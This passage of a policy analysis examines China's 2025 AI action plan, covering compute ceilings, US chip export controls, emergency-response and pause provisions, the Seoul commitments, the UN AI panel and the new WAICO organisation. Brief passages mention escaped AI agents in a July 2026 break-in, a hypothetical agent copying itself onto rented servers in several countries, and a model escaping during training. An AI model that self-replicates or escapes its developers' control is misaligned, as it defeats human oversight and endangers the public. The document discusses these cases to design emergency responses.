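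Even with perfect inspection, a limit on the compute used in a single training run could miss a laboratory that starts from published weights. To cover this case, a rule would have to add the original developer's compute to the laboratory's own, and the laboratory may not know how much the developer used.

### Whether a unified compute standard could help

Point 4 does not define its "unified computing power standard system". A domestic plan on connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, gives a good idea of what Chinese officials usually mean by such standards. It aimed for fairly complete standards, identifiers and rules by 2026. National, regional and industry platforms would collect the identifiers of "public computing power" (公共算力), and leading companies would connect their public capacity. By 2028, users should be able to find spare capacity across the country and get it on demand.

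This is a plan for using chips more fully by sharing idle capacity. An international version would presumably do the same, which fits the rest of Point 4.

It could still help with verification later, because countries can't enforce a common limit without common units. A simple count of operations is ambiguous because a chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones. US export officials handle this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An international standard could adopt a similar measure and specify whether to count active or total parameters. The Chinese identifiers could also help, because a system that can find idle chips already has some record of where the chips are.

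That record would have large gaps, though. "Public computing power" presumably means capacity that owners offer to outside users, so a company's private training cluster might not appear. Knowing that a cluster is busy also doesn't show what it is training.

To support a ceiling, the standard would need at least three things the plan lacks. Developers would have to report large training runs, preferably before starting them. Governments would need a registry that tracked advanced chips from sale to disposal, so that they could detect an unreported cluster by finding chips unaccounted for. Outside inspectors would need the right to visit data centres and compare the reports with the machines. Without these, countries would have a common way to state their training compute but would not be obliged to do so.

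### "Technology barriers" and American chip controls

Point 2 calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" without naming one. US controls on chip exports are the obvious target, though the phrase is broad enough to cover patents or incompatible software. Chinese officials describe the export controls in similar terms. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering with normal trade and with scientific and technological cooperation, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

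The United States introduced its controls on advanced computing in October 2022 and has expanded them unevenly since. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes their purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, both military and civilian. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

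In late 2026 the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Its policy on Nvidia's H200, an older but powerful chip, is less consistent. Since January, officials have been able to consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May they had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026).

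Few of these chips arrived. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals. The gap between approved and delivered chips matters a great deal for training. Alibaba's approved share was 75,000 chips. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so if Alibaba could run all 75,000 together as efficiently as in the European example, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three days.

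Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count together towards that threshold. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to certain US-owned customers.

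An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of that size could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 100 days and would take ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations. The rule is somewhat like a compute limit, but it restricts the speed of a training run rather than its size. It also depends on where a company is headquartered, so an American company can use the same chips to train a model as large as it can afford.

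The rule also introduces some of the monitoring that a common ceiling would need. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. But Washington would receive the information and use it to enforce restrictions on China. Guo called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing might well be as suspicious of an international chip registry.

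Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but their disagreements over chips remained unresolved in late November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

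### What a country short of chips would gain or lose from a ceiling

A government can oppose export controls and still support a compute ceiling that applies to everyone. Suppose one country can carry out a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and its rival can manage only 10²⁶. A common ceiling of 10²⁶ would cut the first country's largest run by 90% and, for now, leave the second country's unchanged. The second country would also be safer from whatever the first might have built. On these numbers, the country with fewer chips should welcome the ceiling, especially if its engineers are good at building strong models with limited compute.

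The second country has less reason to accept a ceiling if it expects to catch up. A ceiling that does not restrict it this year could do so in three years, just as its own chip factories begin to deliver chips. The first country might also keep the models it had trained before the ceiling took effect, so a rule that looked equal would preserve its lead. It could use its spare chips to run more copies of those models, since a limit on training does not restrict use.

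Inspection is another reason for reluctance. To show it was complying, the second country would have to reveal how many advanced chips it had and where they were. That could expose chips obtained despite the export controls and help the first country close the remaining gaps in those controls.

The level of the ceiling and the terms attached to it therefore matter more than the principle of having one. Beijing would have more reason to accept a limit on training runs if it came with freer access to chips for runs below the limit. Washington would then have to give up part of the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect, in return for a promise that nobody can yet verify.

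## Emergency response, capability caps and pause conditions

The action plan comes closest to providing a way to slow or stop AI development in part of one sentence in Point 10, on sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. This clause would probably take effect after something had gone wrong, much later than a compute ceiling, which would apply before anyone had built a dangerous model.

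At Davos in January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In April, three months before Point 10 appeared, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

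### The wording of the emergency clause

The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "the development of emergency response of AI safety risks and threats", which a government could arguably satisfy by holding a conference. The Chinese text, which Huanqiu reprints, is more concrete. It refers to building mechanisms (机制建设) for sharing threat information and handling emergencies, which implies a standing arrangement with contacts, duty officers and agreed steps. A government that had set up no such arrangement after several years would not be doing what the Chinese text calls for.

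The Chinese term for handling emergencies, 应急处置, suggests a late stage of emergency management. In China's National Emergency Response Plan (2025), "handling and rescue" (处置与救援) comes after risk prevention and monitoring, and mostly concerns what officials do once an event has occurred. The clause therefore fits responding to an AI accident better than halting a project that might cause one.

Sharing information doesn't restrain anyone, but it can help a great deal in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. The Straits Times reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for this work. Hugging Face didn't need an intergovernmental mechanism to get GLM-5.2, because anyone can download it.

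Governments can speed up reporting by setting deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues think China could draw on such rules. Point 10 sets no deadline and does not specify who should receive a report.

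Six American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have already agreed to share risk information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argued for direct channels between American and Chinese companies and researchers. But linking companies one by one would be slow, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count she cites. A national contact point in each country would probably work better.

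### What an emergency brake needs

To respond to an AI emergency, governments need an agreed trigger, a body with the authority to act on it, the power to stop the system, and a rule for restarting it. One such emergency would be an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers in three countries.

| Part | What it would mean in this case | What Point 10 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agreed sign of danger, such as unauthorized copies at two or more cloud companies | "Risks and threats", with no level of severity |
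| Authority | A named body that can declare an emergency at any hour | None |
| Power to stop | Orders for the developer to suspend the model and for the cloud companies to shut down the copies | None |
| Rule for restarting | A test to show that the fault is gone, and someone to judge the result | None |

The authority would be especially hard to agree on, because respect for national sovereignty is one of the plan's principles. A Chinese regulator cannot order an American cloud company to shut down a server. The three governments would need a treaty that gave a body the power to order shutdowns, or they would need to agree in advance to issue matching orders within hours.

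The rule for restarting may sound like a detail, but false alarms would make it important. Suppose regulators screen 1,000 models a year and only one is truly dangerous. Their test always catches the dangerous model but also wrongly flags 2% of the others:

1 + (0.02 × 999) ≈ 21 halts a year

Only one of those 21 halts would be justified. Unless the other 20 developers could clear their models quickly, they would press the government to weaken the trigger or abolish it.

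### AI in China's emergency planning

China already has all four parts for other kinds of emergency. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, five months before the action plan. It has four warning levels, from blue up to red, based on urgency, how events are developing and the likely harm. The central leadership takes charge of the gravest events, while the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission coordinates the response to incidents involving networks, data or information security. After issuing a warning, officials may suspend business, work, production and transport where necessary. Whoever started the emergency response declares it over once the danger is gone.

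AI safety appears only once in the emergency plan, in a list of things for officials to monitor that also includes financial anomalies and network data security. It is absent from the plan's definitions of emergencies, which cover natural disasters, accidents, public health and public security. Zhang and colleagues write that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters, and they take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item in a monitoring list is weak evidence for that. Officials have been told to monitor AI, but they have no specific instructions for responding if they find something alarming.

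Officials could perhaps improvise under the emergency plan. The plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents, so they could treat an agent spreading through computer networks as one, and might be able to order a data centre to stop work. The plan also calls for raising the response level decisively for unlikely, high-risk and extreme events. These powers would be much harder to use against a model that had failed a test for dangerous abilities but had not yet caused an incident.

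In September 2025, TC260 supplied some of the missing detail for companies by issuing emergency response guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and follow the phases of the national system, from prevention and monitoring to response and recovery. They are the closest Chinese counterpart to Point 10's emergency clause, but the action plan did not prompt them, because TC260 had released a draft in December 2024.

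Chinese regulators showed in early 2026 that they can move fast. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its users and delete emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues see this as a limited but real case of AI departing from its user's intentions. However, the restriction applied to state bodies, which the government can instruct much as an employer instructs its staff. It would be harder to stop every private copy of an open-source agent.

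An emergency inside an AI laboratory would also be harder to notice. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, according to The Straits Times, though its standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments. An assessor who visits occasionally could easily miss a model that escapes during training.

In his July 2026 speech, Xi repeated the call for emergency systems but did not specify who would have the authority to stop what. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI risk research institute, quotes a version in which he also asks for measures "to forestall loss of control". That phrase is not in the full English text, perhaps because the translations differ.

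### Chinese proposals for halting AI projects

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the most direct proposal for a pause. According to Concordia AI, he wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. The word "temporarily" implies that suspended work could resume. Zhou leaves the trigger to be defined later but insists on strict criteria to prevent abuse.

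Zhou's proposal appeared in an academic journal and has no official status. It would also come after China passes a comprehensive AI law, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one. His call for explicit authority suggests that the State Council does not clearly have this power today.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, recommends international arrangements that governments could activate quickly when they identify potentially catastrophic risks. Governments could then suspend hazardous research and development, halt dangerous deployments, and restrict the flow of money and technology.

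The World Internet Conference released this work in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. China Daily (2025) names two leaders of the project: Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge who directs a programme on AI's future. The contributors also include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, although commenting on a draft does not commit their employers to it.

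Zeng and colleagues list the action plan among China's contributions to AI governance, but they find that the world lacks international mechanisms that could be activated quickly to halt dangerous research. So less than four months after Point 10 called for emergency mechanisms, experts at another Chinese conference said they had yet to be built.

Zeng and colleagues' proposal is also weak on enforcement. They cite the emergency committee under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations as a model for emergency intervention. That committee advises the organization's director-general, who can declare an international emergency but can only recommend what governments should do. A similar AI committee could call for a halt within days but could not impose one. They also envisage a UN platform that gradually creates obligations through international conventions, but negotiating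 those would probably take years. They do not explain how a suspended project would restart.

The proposal is linked to the Chinese government because the internet regulator, the CAC, organizes the conference. Concordia AI thinks the work could therefore shape the regulator's views, but notes that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. The proposal is best read as expert advice.

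Zhang and colleagues focus on preventing emergencies, and they compare prevention to building with fire-resistant materials rather than adding fire escapes. They want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which companies state in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards.

The change would fit into China's existing pre-release checks, which require providers to keep certain documents and pass tests covering 31 risks. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the required documents and would also require tests for catastrophic risks, for which they suggest Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as one option. A TC260 draft from February 2024 is a partial precedent, as it asked providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

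This would be a pause condition only if the required safeguard were a halt. Under the proposal, regulators may also let companies set their own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies mainly cover dangers people can anticipate and measure. For emergencies already under way, they suggest that developers suspend all access to critically dangerous models, including by their own staff, and that cloud companies cut off the hardware a runaway system would need.

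Four of the six authors work at Chinese universities and the other two at Williams College in the United States and the University of Oxford. They presented the paper at an academic conference in Montreal in June 2026, and it has no official standing in China.

The action plan does not include early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, although a group close to the government had already called for them. AI Frontiers reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls for such thresholds in its founding document.

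### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese signatories

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contained a real pause condition 14 months before the action plan. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had accepted them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text.

Each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to check how close its models are to those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company may develop and deploy it further only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguard can do this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

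Crossing the risk threshold triggers a halt, which the company has both the authority and the ability to carry out. Work can resume when safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold. Although the clause is voluntary, it is a restraint provision because it requires a halt under a stated condition.

Its main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic, one of the signatories, dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate when it revised its own policy in February 2026. It cited collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, which is the usual argument for governments imposing the same condition on everyone.

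Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. In its announcement, the UK government highlighted the participation of companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, so three of the eventual 20 signatories were Chinese.

China's government did not join the declaration or the ministerial statement agreed at the AI Seoul Summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union. A larger group of 27 countries, including the US and UK, agreed the ministerial statement with the EU. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, reports that these governments aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris.

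The signatory companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so by December 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish one, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies. Z.AI has since helped Concordia AI write the 2026 guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. The guide is useful, but it advises developers in general, which is different from Z.AI making a promise about its own models.

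The three companies had also been among 17 that accepted a Chinese set of commitments in December 2024. The signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to fund safety teams, test their models and allow more outside oversight. Concordia AI found that the Seoul text emphasizes thresholds for critical risks more than the Chinese commitments do. A company could thus test a model thoroughly, release it whatever the results, and still keep its domestic promises.

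Chinese companies renewed these commitments in July 2025, at the World AI Conference where the action plan was published. The new version calls for stronger assessment of misuse risks in "frontier fields". DeepSeek did not join this second round, AI Frontiers notes, and it had never signed the Seoul text. Yet its December 2026 policy, with separate approvals for putting a model online and publishing its weights, is closer to the Seoul text than anything the three Chinese signatories had published by the end of 2025.

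### Caps, compute limits and pause conditions in comparable texts

If other governments routinely included limits on AI in their declarations, the absence of such limits from China's plan would suggest that Beijing opposed them. Five prominent texts are useful for comparison.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Paris summit of February 2025 mainly promoted AI development, according to Concordia AI, and produced no concrete safety protocols. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan that July. In February 2026, governments at a summit in New Delhi endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security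 in November 2026. It sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Text | Backers | Capability cap | Compute limit | Pause condition | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | None | None | None | Safety testing of frontier models |
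| Paris summit statement (2025) | More than 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | None | None | None | Safety and trust as conditions for AI's benefits |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | US government | None | None, apart from controls on chip exports | None | Security evaluations and preparation for AI incidents |
| Chinese action plan (2025) | World AI Conference | None | None | None | Testing and emergency response |
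| Delhi declaration (2026) | 86 countries and two organizations, including China and the US | None | None | None | Voluntary security measures |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six countries and ten companies, without China or the US | No common limit | None reported | None reported | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts |

The absence of limits is therefore normal for such texts and is weak evidence about China. Suppose a government that opposes limits always leaves them out of its declarations, while a government open to limits leaves them out 90% of the time. Someone who began with a 50% belief that Beijing opposed limits should then move to:

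0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53, or 53%

The 90% figure is a guess, and five texts are too few to establish a rate. But even if governments open to limits left them out only 70% of the time, the result would be just 59%.

The Chinese plan is an imperfect match for the Bletchley, Paris and Delhi texts, which each needed the agreement of dozens of governments. One reluctant country can keep a firm clause out of a consensus document. The Chinese plan names no partners and records no vote, so its drafters may have had more freedom. The American plan is a better comparison because it also came from a single government, one that could command its own agencies. It sets no ceiling on what American companies may build. That omission probably reflects policy, since the Trump administration wanted fewer rules for AI developers, so a lack of limits can be deliberate even when it is normal.

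Other omissions from the action plan are more informative. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about catastrophic harm and problems of human control, but the 2025 plan mentions neither. A warning constrains a government much less than a cap does, and many governments had already agreed to the Bletchley warnings.

The plan also has no pause condition, not even a non-binding one. Its non-binding form can explain why it has no enforceable limits, but its drafters could still have called on countries to "explore" thresholds for suspending dangerous projects, just as they called for exploring tiered management, without binding anyone. Zeng and colleagues made a stronger recommendation at a Chinese conference that November, though as experts rather than on behalf of a government.

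## The United Nations and the new Shanghai organization

Only a body authorized by governments could order an AI project halted in several countries at once, and the action plan does not create one. Point 11 supports two new United Nations bodies, one for scientific advice and one for discussion. On the day the plan came out, the Chinese government also proposed a separate organization, WAICO, to be based in Shanghai. The important question is whether any of the three could negotiate a limit on training frontier AI, check that developers kept to it, or enforce it.

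### Point 11 and the UN as "main channel"

Point 11 calls on all parties to carry out the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement from September 2024, and the Global Digital Compact attached to it. It makes the UN the "main channel" for this work and names the digital divide as a central concern. It also supports creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

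Describing the UN as the "main channel" identifies where governments should talk but gives the UN no new powers, and Point 11 also asks for respect for national sovereignty. The word "main" leaves room for other channels, which suited China because it was about to propose one.

Supporting the two bodies required little of China, because UN members had already agreed to create them in the Pact, ten months before the action plan. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after the plan. Point 11 therefore has a clearer result than most of the plan, though the plan probably contributed little to it.

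### What the panel and the dialogue may do

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so their governments cannot formally instruct them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Although American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, the two countries can hold at most four seats between them.

The panel has to summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel could report, for example, that most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but it could not tell governments to ban training above that level. It could probably compare the likely effects of several limits, as climate scientists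 do with emission scenarios, and leave the choice to governments.

The panel is also limited to summarizing existing research. It does not run its own tests and cannot make a company hand over results. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and does not disclose it, the panel cannot include it in its summaries.

The resolution also confines both bodies to non-military AI. That boundary is hard to draw for frontier models, because an army can adapt a model that a company trained for office work. It would also leave a gap in any limit built on the panel's or the dialogue's work, because a defence ministry's own frontier training run would fall outside both mandates, however large it was. Inspectors who had to stay out of military data centres could not rule out a prohibited run inside one. The action plan doesn't mention military AI either, so the exclusion doesn't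 narrow what Point 11 supports.

The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other groups, held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, open-source models and the needs of developing countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion. They can record that some delegations favoured a limit on training even if no government has agreed to one.

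The resolution gives governments that want limits on AI one small opening. The co-chairs of the New York session are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could try to have limits included in those understandings. Even then, limits would only be a topic for later negotiation, and a treaty would still be a long way off.

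### The first report and the Geneva session

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

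The first finding in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports the panel's warning that countries that make policy without scientific evidence will be at a greater disadvantage.

The finding about measurement is a problem for supporters of a capability cap, but less so for supporters of a compute limit, which depends less on such tests. It could also be a reason to go slowly until the tests improve. Under its mandate, the panel cannot recommend any of these options.

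The panel took care not to seem alarmist. Its executive summary promises a balanced analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism, and calls AI's potential benefits enormous. Chinese academics liked this restraint. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, praised the experts for agreeing on several core issues in a very short time and described their task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, as a basis for policy discussion.

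The first session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July. Delegations had only five days to study the report beforehand, although more than 30 of the 40 panel members were due to attend and could explain it. The United Nations said the panel would continue to publish regular assessments and shorter briefs on particular themes. These may be more useful than the yearly report, because frontier AI changes a lot within a year.

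### WAICO from proposal to treaty

Nine days after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai. The Chinese government had given few details when it proposed the organization a year earlier. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

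Xi Jinping promoted the proposed organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, and China was stepping up its preparations by June 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing, however, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

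Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi opened the World AI Conference, and Guterres attended the ceremony. Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the total had reached 38, Xinhua reported, citing Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun.

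After signing a treaty, a country usually must ratify or accept it before the treaty binds it. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). Guo said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This instruction suggests that the Chinese government keeps the official record of which countries have joined.

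WAICO does not yet appear to be operating. In November, Guo spoke of pushing ahead with preparations and getting it into operation, which suggests that it did not yet have staff and a programme.

### Aims, functions and voting

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization, so it is not a UN agency, though it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

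The new organization's three main functions are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states. A Xinhua report from 19 July describes three priorities for the organization's work, which overlap with these functions.

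| Function or priority | What it could contribute to a limit on frontier training |
|---|---|
| Harmonizing technical standards | Common units for compute and common test methods |
| Making AI systems work together | Nothing obvious |
| Supporting open source | Probably a hindrance, since nobody can recall published weights |
| Building AI capacity in developing countries | Trained testers, if members chose to include them |
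| Matching countries' needs with technology and suppliers | Nothing; it would spread the use of AI |
| Supporting the UN and the Global Digital Compact | A group of states that could propose a limit at the UN |

The aims include safety, and RCC also lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among the objectives. But none of these functions involves testing frontier models, collecting accident reports or inspecting data centres. WAICO is most likely to address safety through its standards work. It could develop the common test methods that countries need before they can recognize one another's safety assessments, as Point 12 proposes, though it could just as easily spend its first years on data formats and translation tools.

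The order of priorities also seems to have changed. Ma's proposal in 2025 began with technical and ethical guidelines. A year later the first priority was capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. In November Guo described the work as practical cooperation for the Global South (developing countries), so that all could share the benefits of AI. This may reflect what the prospective members asked for, since a government without a large data centre has little immediate use for guidelines on frontier models.

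Xinhua's July report also contains a promise that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its development of AI. The promise leaves room for limits that members decide are necessary. Chinese officials may have meant it to reassure governments that feared having to choose between Beijing and Washington. Still, an organization that recruits members by promising few constraints would have some trouble proposing a ceiling on training later.

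According to Xinhua, the treaty covers WAICO's structure, decision procedures and membership. Xinhua's account doesn't include the voting rule or the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect, and neither does China's ratification decision, which is a single sentence approving the agreement.

The voting rule would matter a great deal for a limit. Xinhua says that members will respect sovereign equality and consult one another, which would suit decisions by consensus. Suppose each of the 38 members had a 95% chance of accepting a proposed limit and decided independently. The chance that all of them accepted would be:

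0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

Real governments influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, particularly if China pressed for agreement. Majority voting would avoid the veto, but if a majority could bind everyone, 20 members that train no frontier models could restrict Chinese companies against Beijing's wishes. China is unlikely to have accepted that for a technology it considers strategic. WAICO's decisions on such matters will more plausibly be recommendations, or bind only the members that agree to them.

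### Members and absentees

According to Stan, the original signatories besides China were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones. The African members included South Africa, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Algeria*. The Asian members included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

The United States, Britain, Canada and every European Union member were absent. China is probably the only member whose companies train models close to the frontier. If WAICO adopted a compute limit and every member obeyed it, the limit would mainly slow Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and their Chinese competitors, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could continue as before. Beijing can restrict its own companies without a treaty, and it would have little reason to use one that left their American rivals free.

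The other members could still help with monitoring. Indonesia and Brazil belong to WAICO and are among the countries named in Washington's November rule on advanced chips. Their governments could require local data centres to report large training runs. A system that covered China and the places where its companies rent chips would be a useful half of a verification arrangement, but Washington would have to supply the other half. Nothing Chinese officials have said about WAICO suggests they are planning such a system.

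### Could either route limit frontier training?

| Body | Negotiate a limit | Monitor compliance | Enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | Can assess published evidence but cannot inspect | No |
| UN dialogue | Can discuss one, with only a summary as the result | No | No |
| WAICO | Perhaps among its members, without the US | No inspection among its reported functions | No enforcement among its reported functions |

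None of the three could do the job at present. People who see them as a usable start accept this but argue that international bodies have to begin somewhere. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. His remark was friendly but was not an endorsement, as one would expect from a guest of the host government who also runs the organization that Point 11 calls the main channel.

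A commentary in China's state newspaper Economic Daily makes the case more urgently, arguing that technology is advancing much faster than governance, that governance is badly fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say in it. The last complaint is reasonable, since a dangerous model could harm people in countries that had no part in deciding whether to build it. Fragmentation is a less convincing argument for WAICO, because a new organization without the United States or the EU could easily add to the problem. Western governments have also contributed to fragmentation, for instance with the Paris Call, which China did not sign.

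The history of climate policy gives some support for starting small. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also gives advice without prescribing policy, published its first assessment in 1990. Governments adopted a climate convention two years later and agreed on binding emission targets for richer countries in 1997. The UN's AI panel might help lead to a treaty in the same way. But if its July 2026 report led to binding limits on the same schedule, they would arrive in 2033, which would be very slow for AI.

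The closest precedent for WAICO is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and it now also inspects nuclear sites around the world, which shows that one organization can combine development aid with monitoring. However, the agency's founders wrote safeguards into its statute, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and its reported functions do not include inspection.

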